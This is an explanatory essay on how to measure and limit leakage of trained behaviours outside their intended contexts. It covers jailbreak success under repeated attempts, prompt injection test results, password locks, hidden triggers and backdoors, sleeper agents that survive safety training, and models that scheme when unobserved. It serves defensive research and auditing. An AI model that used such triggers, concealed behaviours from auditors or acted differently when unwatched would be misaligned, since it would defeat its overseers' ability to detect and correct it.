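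*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that knowledge is too entangled across a network for developers to divide the parameters cleanly. Its method instead steers the model's activations according to the user's permissions. GRAM's results are evidence against that view, at least for models that learn the separation from the start of training. Those results are still preliminary, Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in its production models, and the researchers have yet to work out how to train such a model to follow instructions.

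Adapters are an older answer to the same problem. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divided a collection of documents among adapters so that an organisation could control who had access to which documents and delete some of them later. Roland and colleagues warn that LoRA may be too small to hold everything a model learns about a subject in pretraining. This limit should matter much less for a behaviour such as writing in capitals, which a model can learn from a few thousand examples.

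## How adversarial users change the standard

A distributional claim covers inputs that arrive in the proportions $D$ describes. An adversarial user, someone who chooses inputs to activate a behaviour outside its intended use, doesn't sample from $D$. If a cue triggers the behaviour, the user can send it every time, however rare it is in ordinary traffic.

One model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time when prompts used a coding template. Suppose that 1% of a product's traffic contains such a template and that the model gives no harmful answers to the rest. The average rate of harmful answers is then about 0.22%, which meets a distributional limit of 0.5%. But a user who sends the template ten times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

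If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A developer can use this formula to set the threshold $t$ of a worst-case standard. To keep an attacker's chance of success at or below $s$ over $N$ attempts, $t$ must be at most $1-(1-s)^{1/N}$, which is close to $s/N$ when $s$ is small. For a 1% chance over a thousand attempts, $t$ must be at most about one in 100,000.

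As long as every prompt stays outside the intended context, this bound holds even if the attacker uses earlier answers to choose each new prompt, because $p(x)$ is at most $t$ for all of those prompts. A limit on the average $p(x)$ doesn't give this protection, because the attacker can choose the inputs where $p(x)$ is highest.

### When attempts differ in difficulty

The 22.3% figure is an average over eight questions, but someone who repeats one question succeeds at that question's rate. If the rate were 44.6% on half of the questions and zero on the rest, ten attempts at one question would nearly always succeed at least once in the first half and never in the second, so the overall success rate would be about 50%, not the 92% implied by the average.

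Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the success rate per attempt varies across harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests that yield a harmful answer within $N$ attempts is then approximately

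$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success rates near zero, so extra attempts help slowly. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, a single attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time on average. If every request had that rate, a hundred attempts would succeed on 99.99% of them. Under the Beta distribution, they succeed on 74%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the pattern in the same way: the chance of repeated failure falls exponentially on any one prompt, but much more slowly on average, because some prompts hardly ever give way.

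Attacks can rank differently after many attempts than after one. Feng and colleagues found that randomly altering letters in a request worked less often against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt than a specially trained attack model did. The random alterations had overtaken the attack model by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the attack model. Feng and colleagues' method predicted the results of 1,000 attempts from 100 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts gave an error of 12.0 points, partly because it treats success as impossible for any request with none in 100 attempts.

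Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 report on those models' safety tests, contains a check on the independence assumption. The relevant tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Some runs included probes that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions. The last column below shows the calculated number of scenarios that would have failed if each attempt had independently had the average chance of success.

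| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Expected at a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Opus 5, with probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5, with probes | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 7 |

The Opus and Sonnet figures are for models that reason before answering. The uniform rate overestimates the number of vulnerable scenarios every time, because the successes cluster in the weaker ones. This matters little if an attacker can choose which scenario to target. The clustering also means that a large improvement in the average can leave many scenarios vulnerable. The probes cut Fable 5.1's success rate per attempt by a factor of 4.5, but the number of vulnerable scenarios fell by less than half.

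Anthropic describes this test as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers seldom know the exact deployment, and each further attempt may expose them. The effect of exposure depends on $p$. Suppose that every failed attempt carries a chance $d$ of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With $d$ at 1%, an attack that works 0.1% of the time has a 9% chance of succeeding before the account closes, while one that works 22.3% of the time has a 97% chance. Monitoring therefore helps when the worst-case rate is already low, but it is a poor substitute for a low rate. Anyone who can easily open new accounts can also keep trying after one is closed.

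### Four kinds of user

How much protection a developer needs depends on what users can control.

| User | What they control | Quantity that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Requests made for their own purposes | Average of $p(x)$ over $D$ |
| User who probes | Any prompt the product accepts, for $N$ attempts | Chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts |
| User who knows the trigger or writes the system prompt | The trigger itself | $p(x)$ when the trigger is present |
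| User who can fine-tune the weights | The model | Cost of training the behaviour back in |

For ordinary users, the right evidence is random samples of traffic and forecasts that extend those samples to large deployments. These users may encounter a trigger by accident, but only as often as it comes up in their work.

A user who probes for triggers is limited by their budget and by how easy the triggers are to find. The true maximum of $p(x)$ can overstate this risk, because it may belong to a string that nobody will ever guess. A more useful figure is the success rate of a capable search with the same access as a real attacker and at least as many attempts. The search should adapt its attacks to the model under test, because good results on a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, as Anthropic warns.

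The difficulty of finding a trigger doesn't protect against someone who already knows it. People publish prompts that work, so once one person finds the trigger, every later user may be able to learn it. Customers who build products on a model through its API usually write the system prompt themselves, so if they learn an inoculation prompt they can use it word for word, however rarely the behaviour appears in other contexts.

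Once users can change the weights, $p(x)$ for the released model no longer describes the model they run. The important quantity is then how much work the released weights save them, compared with training the behaviour into some other model. The weights save no work if the behaviour is writing in capital letters, because that habit is so easy to teach. They could save a lot if the behaviour depends on restricted knowledge that is expensive to collect. The relevant protection in that case is to keep the knowledge out of the weights, because someone who can retrain the model can bring back a dormant behaviour with little difficulty.

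### What an attacker gains and who is harmed

A successful attack does not necessarily justify a stricter standard. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with industry partners in 2026, uses four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. If the jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the scoring stops and the finding counts as merely informational. The criteria do not include how often ordinary users would come across the jailbreak.

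How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing, even though the model does exactly the same thing.

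By this test, adversarial users need not change the standard for stray capital letters. A user who deliberately gets a French assistant to produce capitals gains nothing they couldn't type themselves, and nobody else sees the result. A low average $p(x)$ over realistic traffic is enough, even if a determined user can make $p(x)$ equal to 1.

Anthropic designed its scale for cyberattacks, where the danger is the expertise an attacker gains. But a confined behaviour can do harm without making the attacker more capable, as when a chatbot reveals one customer's password to another. A developer should therefore also ask who is harmed. If a person works hard to extract reckless financial advice and then follows it, the harm falls mostly on that person, and developers can reasonably disagree about how much to do to prevent it. If the harm falls on people who had no part in the conversation, the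 developer has to plan for the inputs an attacker would choose.

The attacker may not be a user. In prompt injection, an outsider writes part of what the model reads, and the harm falls on the user whose agent follows the outsider's instructions. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of following the instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Each account receives only one attempt, so a limit on attempts per account would not help. A product whose customers are all honest can still need a worst-case standard if it reads text from strangers.

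### When the user supplies the intended context

Even a model that meets the worst-case standard perfectly may offer no protection. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that a particular user can make the model read. The highest elicitation probability available to that user is

$$\max_{x \in R}\; p(x)$$

The worst-case standard limits $p(x)$ only outside the intended context $C$. If $R$ contains even one input from $C$, the maximum of $p(x)$ over $R$ can be close to 1 without any leakage. For example, a developer might train a model to write working exploits only when the prompt states that the user is an authorised security tester. Even if the behaviour were perfectly confined to that context, the model would write exploits for anyone who typed the statement.

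Confining a behaviour to a context protects other people only if something stops the wrong users from creating that context. Anthropic describes this difficulty when explaining which requests Claude Fable 5 should block. Professional testers break into systems as part of their daily work, and their requests differ from criminal ones in who is asking and with what authority. The wording of a request can't show either, so Anthropic decided to block such requests until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

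A later release moved that decision out of the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The relevant context is then an approved account, which a user cannot create by writing a prompt. Attackers can steal accounts and approved staff can misuse them, but these are familiar security problems with known remedies.

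#### Locking a behaviour behind a password

Inoculation prompting creates this problem as a side effect, because after training, a sentence reliably brings out a trait the developer never wanted. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to restrict access to that sentence by adding a password to Stratified Inoculation Prompting.

The contaminated examples, which show the unwanted trait, have the inoculation prompt and the correct password. Of the safe examples, 30% have the same inoculation prompt and 70% have one of the usual control prompts. In each of these two safe groups, three quarters of the examples also have a randomly chosen wrong password, and the rest have none. The model is therefore trained on many examples that request the trait with a wrong or missing password and give a safe response.

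The researchers compared long random strings with passwords that the model reads as a single token, and found that single tokens separated the two behaviours more cleanly. They chose "dziew", which is one token in every model they tested and appeared nowhere else in their data. They then tested leaving the password out, replacing it with wrong or alternative tokens, and changing its case. In every setting, the correct password produced much more of the unwanted trait than the most effective variant. The same was true of wider misalignment in the two harmful-advice settings, and the wanted trait stayed close to its level in models trained without passwords.

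A one-token password is a weak secret, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows only 100,000 passwords. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest a better option, a token that users can't send. Llama 3.1 has reserved tokens, which are unused vocabulary entries. They gave one of these a neutral starting value, the average of the model's existing token representations, and it worked about as well as a rare word. The software that serves the model could block that token or strip it from user input. Secrecy would then matter much less, because even a user who knew the password couldn't send it.

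However, in some settings the correct token brought out part of the unwanted trait even under a neutral prompt, so the lock does not strictly require both the token and an instruction. The token is better understood as the trigger itself, and a single failure to strip it could expose the trait to people who never asked for it. Users with access to the weights can insert the token themselves, so the lock does not protect against them.

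After stripping, only the leakage without the password remains. The researchers measured it on a short list of variants they chose, which is good evidence about accidental activation but weaker evidence about what a determined user could find. They also trained the model on some safe examples under rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, without a password. This sharply reduced the trait under new rephrasings, but its rate under the exact prompt stayed high and almost unchanged. They haven't tested whether any of these boundaries survive later reinforcement learning.

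### Testing triggers as security controls

Other researchers have proposed hidden triggers as protection in their own right, under the name "positive backdoors". Li and Kim (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that this name overstates the protection. They call the mechanism Secret Alignment and want developers to assume it is insecure until tests show otherwise. To support their argument, they rebuilt three published systems on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

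SudoLM is meant to withhold restricted knowledge, such as medical advice, unless the user supplies a secret key. It is designed to stop attackers who can send prompts but have neither the key nor the weights. Instructional Fingerprinting helps a publisher prove that it created a model. A few secret phrases make the model return a fixed word, even after someone else has taken the weights and fine-tuned them. SafeTrigger is for companies that let customers fine-tune models on their own data. The company adds a few safe answers to the customer's data under a hidden prompt, and later puts that prompt in front of every request to bring out safe behaviour.

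Li and Kim judge such systems on six properties.

| Property | What it asks | One of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does the trigger reliably produce the behaviour? | Fingerprints worked 100% of the time |
| Harmlessness | Do the model's normal abilities survive? | SafeTrigger lowered a mathematics score from 24.0% to 18.4% |
| Persistence | Does the link survive further training? | SudoLM's accuracy on medical access fell from 93.0% to 71.5% after one round of ordinary fine-tuning |
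| Efficiency | How much data and computing does it need? | Fingerprinting took 128 examples and under a minute |
| Robustness | Does it withstand altered inputs and attackers? | SudoLM's bypass rate for medical questions rose from 0.3% to 45.7% under a jailbreak |
| Reliability | What else can go wrong in use? | A rival could add its own fingerprint and claim the model |

SudoLM's two bypass rates show how much the choice of standard matters. A developer who asked only direct medical questions without the key could have reported 0.3% leakage, which many distributional limits would allow. The jailbreak raised that rate about 170-fold on the same model. When the restricted material was facts about particular fictional authors, the bypass rate was already 66.9% for direct questions.

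The fingerprinting training data included eight examples with similar but wrong phrases, yet random phrases in a similar template still produced the fingerprint in 50.9% of 112 tests. Phrases close in meaning to the real ones produced it in all 16 tests. The fingerprint apparently depended largely on the surrounding template, so an outsider who guessed the template wouldn't need the secret phrase.

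SafeTrigger had a different weakness. After training on harmful data, the model answered over 95% of harmful requests, and SafeTrigger cut that share to 5.5%. But its opponents control most of the training data, and when Li and Kim trained in a competing trigger that encouraged harmful answers, the share rose to 18.8% even with the safe trigger present. Such an opponent, the fourth kind of user in the table above, can weaken the protection considerably with only partial control of the training.

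Li and Kim attribute the differences to how much the model has to decide. A fingerprint links a few phrases to one output, which a model can memorise. SudoLM's model has to judge whether a question concerns restricted knowledge and whether the key is present, then choose among a wide range of answers. In their conference slides, Li and Kim rate SudoLM the weakest overall. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one system of each type and on a small model from 2023. Larger models may make these judgements better.

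Some people object that backdoors are inherently malicious and that nobody should legitimise them as a defence. Li and Kim reply that a neutral name makes it easier to state who the opponent is and what the mechanism must achieve. Others think good benchmark results are enough, but Li and Kim argue that a trigger can pass a narrow test and still fail after further training or under deliberate attack. Their own figures for SudoLM support this.

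The remaining objection is that access control belongs to cryptography and conventional software, which can give stronger guarantees than a trained habit. Li and Kim accept this. They defend triggers only as an additional layer that is easy to add and that some developers will use anyway, and they ask for evidence in proportion to the security claimed. On the evidence so far, the objection is right wherever failure would harm other people. In those cases, ordinary software should control who can create the context, and training should limit what happens when that software fails. The reserved-token password already works this way, because the model learns the link between the token and the behaviour while the server controls whether the token reaches the model.

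## Choosing a standard for research organisms

Research organisms aren't deployed to customers, so they have no real traffic from which to define a distribution $D$. Their inputs come from experiments, and how well a behaviour has to stay in its context depends on the experiment's purpose. *Three types of model organism*, a short forum post, sorts organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety method. Natural organisms show how a failure can arise in realistic training, as when narrow fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment. Constructed organisms have a feared property, such as a hidden goal, that researchers trained in directly using whatever method worked.

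One commenter couldn't see how worst-case organisms differ from constructed ones, since researchers train the behaviour directly into both. The reply was that a worst-case organism has to be difficult but needn't be realistic, while a constructed one has to behave like the real case but needn't be difficult. Sharp confinement is therefore usually an advantage in a worst-case organism but may be a flaw in a constructed one.

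### Organisms for stress tests

An early example of a stress-test organism is a model that hides an ability until it sees a password. *Password-locked models*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes small models that solved easy problems every time but hard ones only when the prompt contained the password. The experiments tested whether evaluators could bring out the hidden ability without the password. On sums with seven or more numbers, reinforcement learning without the password barely improved the models' accuracy, so evaluators who relied on it would have underestimated the models. On a second task, writing enthusiastic product reviews, reinforcement learning found good answers easily.

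Later work built near-misses into the training data. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), 80% of the examples with deliberately weak answers had a wrong password and 20% had none. The wrong passwords included "Password: 1234" and several remarks about swordfish, so the model couldn't learn that any odd sentence unlocks it.

Sleeper agents, which Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2024, are models that behave well until a trigger appears. Researchers use them to test safety training. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the triggered behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better. Low leakage is essential to this test because, if the model also misbehaved without the trigger, safety training would penalise the behaviour directly,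 making the test easier than intended.

Reliable activation matters too. If an organism responds to its trigger only half the time, an auditor might find the trigger, see a normal answer and move on. The audit would then have failed partly because of how the organism was built.

#### How much leakage makes a test too easy

The relevant inputs are those an auditor will use. The formula that bounds an attacker's chance of success over many attempts also gives the highest average leakage rate a designer can accept on these inputs. If an audit includes 200 answers from outside the intended context and the designer accepts at most a 5% chance of one or more leaks, the highest acceptable rate is 0.026%, or about one answer in 3,900.

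Few organisms are likely to meet that limit. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. The quirk leaked into an average of 0.14% of the trained models' answers to unrelated prompts, and 1.0% at most, compared with 0.02% for models without the quirk. An audit of 200 answers has a 24% chance of including a leak at a rate of 0.14%, and an 87% chance at 1.0%. Models that had the quirk only because their prompt instructed them to show it leaked in up to 12.5% of answers, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

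The limit is strict, because one stray mention of a submarine wouldn't tell an auditor much. Szablewski and colleagues therefore also ran a more direct check, which counts only the leaks that an auditor would recognise. They gave samples of each model's answers to a language model that hadn't been told the quirk and prompted it to guess. The guesses came fairly close for one group of submarine models, so the researchers excluded that group from their main results.

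Leakage can also make a good method look bad. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries out a test of whose approval a model seeks on three organisms, trained to serve the user, the automated grader and the company's leadership respectively. The user-serving organism claimed to serve the grader on 5% of questions and the leadership on 7%, while the other two gave off-target answers at most 2% of the time. In later tests, the grader appeared to influence the user-serving organism, and the paper lists that organism's weak training as one possible reason.

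#### What AuditBench requires

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, for testing auditing tools. Each model must show its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama 3.3 70B on 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, and must rarely confess when asked about hidden behaviours. The researchers first reported that training against confessions cut their rate from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and from 9% to 1% for models trained on example conversations.

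Neither requirement limits leakage. The conversation-trained models saw ordinary chats in half of their training examples, along with some borderline scenarios, but this training choice doesn't measure how much the behaviours leak. Some of the behaviours also have very broad contexts. An automated auditor using only ordinary prompting found the model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It rarely found "contextual optimism", where the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Anyone comparing auditing tools on such models should know how often the behaviour appears on routine prompts, because a high score may mean only that the behaviour was easy to find.

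A training error can also make an organism easy to identify. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models finished their own message and then wrote the user's next one. A data error affecting 11.2% of the training pairs for one method caused this. Corrected data reduced the rate in the worst model from 66.3% to 0.6% on prompts chosen to reveal the problem. If the error had remained, an auditor could have learned to recognise these organisms without discovering their hidden behaviour.

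#### Is the organism really harder than the real case?

Researchers hope that a safety method that works on a worst-case organism will also work on the real model, because the organism is strictly harder. One commenter on *Three types of model organism* called relying on this a bad security mindset. Another argued that researchers can use organisms to show that a failure exists, but never to prove that none does. The author replied that researchers should have good reason to believe the organism is harder, rather than merely hope it is.

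There are few good reasons to expect a tool that reads a model's internals to work on real cases because it worked on research organisms. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their organisms may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. Szablewski and colleagues found that internal methods often did worse on organisms made by more realistic training. It is safer to infer from failure on an organism that a method could also fail on a real case. *Password-locked models* points out that if evaluators underestimate a password-locked model, a capable deceptive model could fool them too, but success with the locked model wouldn't show that they could catch the deceptive one. Success is even weaker evidence if the organism's behaviour leaks outside its intended context, since the method may have had help that a real case wouldn't provide.

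### Natural organisms

When researchers want to know how far a behaviour spreads by itself, leakage is the result they are measuring. Setting a limit on leakage in advance would mean discarding the most interesting models. Adding negative examples would change the spread the researchers are trying to observe, unless the training process under study already includes such examples.

For research organisms, the standard applies to how leakage is measured. Researchers should report leakage separately for several kinds of input, with confidence bounds, and compare it with a control model trained on similar but harmless data. Testing with only one kind of prompt can miss leakage. In one experiment on conditional misalignment by Dubiński and colleagues, the rate of misaligned answers was 2% without a system prompt and 13% with some system prompts.

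The number of distinct prompts also matters. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) first tested an organism with broad misalignment on eight questions, then on 48 more to see whether the result depended on the small set. The larger test collected 25 answers to each question, or 1,200 per model. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 would give about as much information as 350 independent answers. That is enough to estimate a rate of several per cent, but not to show that leakage is below one in a thousand.

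### Constructed organisms

A constructed organism is useful to the extent that it resembles the models people fear, so the boundary on its behaviour can be too sharp as well as too loose. Accidental behaviours often appear on near-misses, inputs that resemble the intended context but fall outside it. If an organism is trained not to show its behaviour on many near-misses, ordinary prompting may be less likely to reveal that behaviour than it would be in a real model. Using the organism to estimate how often real problems escape testing would then probably give too high a figure.

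The right standard is therefore a range for leakage, based on what is known about the real case. When little is known, researchers can build several organisms with different amounts of leakage and see whether their conclusions change. *Three types of model organism* similarly recommends building the same kind of organism through several independent training processes and trusting the behaviours that recur.

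Szablewski and colleagues show why matching the activation and leakage rates isn't enough. They adjusted seven training methods so that nearly all models with the same quirk showed it at rates within about six percentage points of a reference model's. Tools for reading the models' internals still varied widely in how well they found the quirk. It was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, and usually much harder when the model had learned it from another model's answers.

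Training can also damage an organism in ways its activation rate doesn't reveal. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking its general knowledge, its conversation and the naturalness of its written reasoning and internal activations. They tested reasoning by showing a language model examples from the organism and the original model, then asking it to identify the source of new ones. If it does no better than chance, the organism passes. Wang and colleagues also found that they could undo some of the damage by averaging the organism's weights with the original model's:

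$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

In one organism with a bias about patients' ages, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 barely changed the activation and leakage rates, while the organism's medical accuracy and reasoning moved back towards the original model's. When $q$ was 0.6 or lower, the bias became too weak.

Another test of realism is whether a developer would have kept the model. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studies models whose behaviour depends on whether anyone is overseeing them. These models scored the same as the original models on truthfulness, sycophancy and refusing harmless requests, but differently on compliance with harmful requests. According to the paper, a developer would be unlikely to discard such a model or investigate it deeply.

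#### A clean boundary in the answers only

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives an example of a behaviour sharply confined to its intended context. The researchers trained several organisms on data that was 90% ordinary instructions, with the rest split about evenly between examples of the behaviour and near-miss prompts with normal answers. One organism was trained to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a prompt expressed obsession with the series. In testing, it did this on every prompt that should have triggered it and on essentially none of the others.

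To look for traces inside the organism, the researchers took a clean model and trained it to reproduce the organism's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts didn't contain the trigger, so the clean model had no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour. The two models' activations should then differ most on prompts that involve it. For a group $G$ of ten prompts, the score was

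$$z(G) = \frac{\bar{s}(G)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{s}(G)$ is the average difference between the two models' activations, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference on ordinary prompts.

Prompts about Harry Potter without any obsession scored 6.09, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 5.01. (Other parts of the paper put the second figure at about 3.) Any score above 1.645 would place a group in roughly the top 5%. Neither kind of prompt makes the organism quote Voldemort. They probably score high because the model has to work out whether a prompt meets the condition, and a near-miss sets off part of that process. Real triggers scored about 204, so the model separates them from near-misses, but it doesn't treat near-misses like ordinary prompts.

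Clean answers are therefore good evidence about leakage, but they are poor evidence that the organism would be hard to audit for someone with access to the activations. Such an auditor could start with the high-scoring near-misses and work towards the trigger. The traces were also hard to remove. When the researchers penalised them during training, the organism responded to fewer than half of its triggers. But they tried this on only one organism, and they warn that organisms built for a study may be easier to detect than behaviours that arise naturally.

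### A sample specification

Wang and colleagues set thresholds for both activation and leakage. A model meant to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman had to give the biased answer in at least 75% of cases with a female patient and at most 5% of matched cases without one. For two other biases the thresholds were 60% and 30%, because the original model already chose the biased option about a quarter of the time. Of the 603 models they trained, 163 passed.

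Each rate came from 50 questions, so a 5% limit allows two biased answers. Two in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. Choosing the best of many models on the same questions also favours models that scored well by chance, so the chosen model needs a final test on new questions.

A stricter specification might suit a model built to lie whenever a code word appears in its system prompt, so that researchers can test lie detectors on it. Suppose auditors will see about 200 answers without the code word. The original model should reliably answer the chosen questions correctly, so that a false answer is unlikely to be an honest mistake.

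| Requirement | Limit | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation with the code word | At least 90% | 300 questions | At least 279 lies |
| Leakage on auditors' usual prompts | At most 0.026% | 11,700 prompts | No lies |
| Leakage on near-misses | At most 1% | 600 prompts, 60 from each of ten families | At most one lie |
| Exposure without the code word | At most 5% of audits | 59 blind audits | None reports the lying |
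| Natural reasoning | Close to the original model's | A judge guesses the source of 100 samples | At most 58 correct |

The first four limits each hold with 95% confidence if the model gives one answer per prompt and the prompts are independent draws. In the last row, a judge who only guessed would exceed 58 about 4% of the time. The 59 audits, at 200 answers each, can also supply the 11,700 answers for the leakage test. Researchers should run the same audits on a control to learn how often auditors report lying where there is none. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of its five organisms with a suitable control, trained on the same user prompts but always with well-behaved answers.

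The near-miss families could include other code words, misspellings, fragments, synonyms, translations and the code word's ordinary meaning. The designer also has to specify whether the code word counts when it appears in a quotation or in the user's message. If none of the 60 prompts in a family triggers the behaviour, the leakage rate for that family could still be nearly 5%, so a designer who is especially worried about misspellings should test more of them.

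The standard in the second row is hard to meet. One lie in 11,700 answers is enough to fail, so even an organism whose true leakage rate is a fifth of the limit would fail nearly half the time. A designer who finds this too strict could allow a few lies in a larger sample or accept a higher chance of exposure. For a constructed organism, a target range would replace the limit on near-misses. If auditors will have access to activations, the designer should also publish the organism's internal scores on near-misses, since nobody has established what a realistic score would be.

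### Containing a dangerous organism

An organism that meets this specification may still be unsafe to share. The specification limits accidental leakage, but it doesn't stop anyone who knows the trigger or can fine-tune the weights from eliciting the behaviour. *Password-locked models* predicts that fine-tuning on good answers would remove a password lock extremely quickly, but doesn't test this.

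The protection therefore has to come from controlling who can get the model. The activation-matched fine-tuning paper used organisms that produced sexist content or made manipulative romantic advances to distressed users. It released its detection code but withheld the harmful models and the training examples that showed the behaviour. Wang and colleagues released their biased medical models publicly, but those models mostly pick the wrong option in multiple-choice questions, so they are of very little use to a malicious user.

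One commenter on *Password-locked models* suggested replacing the trained lock with two models and ordinary software that checks the password. This would be cheaper and more reliable, but anyone who read the code would see the check, making the setup unsuitable for an experiment about hidden behaviour. A laboratory can get some of the same protection by training the organism as an adapter, as *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* does, then keeping the adapter on a restricted server and loading it only for approved experiments.

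## Choosing a standard for persona products

Many chatbots let users choose a personality, and the company usually wants that personality to appear only for users who chose it. Unlike a research organism, such a product has real traffic, so the natural choice of $D$ for the distributional standard is everything users send while the personality is switched off. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually well-documented case of a personality's behaviour leaking into conversations where it was switched off.

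### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't look alarming at the time.

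The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt described a playful mentor and instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

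During training, OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model wrote more of them. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit and could spread it to other prompts. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

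The two rates could have risen together because of some other common cause, and OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison run without the reward. But the explanation is plausible, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately produced a similar spread. They trained small models to mention goblins under a generic assistant prompt, and the models did so in 39% to 51% of answers under other prompts.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex not to talk about them unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people noticed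 this odd instruction, and the discussion apparently prompted OpenAI to publish its account.

### Ratios, shares and rates

OpenAI's two percentages are enough to compare how often goblins appeared per response with and without Nerdy:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Responses in the Nerdy personality were 78 times as likely as others to mention a goblin, but a third of all mentions came from outside that personality, so the behaviour sounds well confined by the first figure and poorly confined by the second. Neither figure shows how many people saw a goblin mentioned outside the Nerdy personality, because that depends on the absolute rate, which OpenAI plots in a chart but doesn't state.

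Suppose Nerdy mentioned goblins in 1% of its responses and ChatGPT gives a billion responses a day. The rate outside Nerdy would then be about 1 in 7,800. The table shows how different changes affect each measure.

| Situation | Ratio | Share of mentions outside Nerdy | Rate outside Nerdy | Stray mentions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's percentages | 78 | 33% | 0.013% | 125,000 |
| Mentions double everywhere | 78 | 33% | 0.026% | 250,000 |
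| Nerdy grows to 10% of responses | 78 | 10% | 0.013% | 115,000 |
| OpenAI retires Nerdy | None | 100% | 0.013% | 128,000 |

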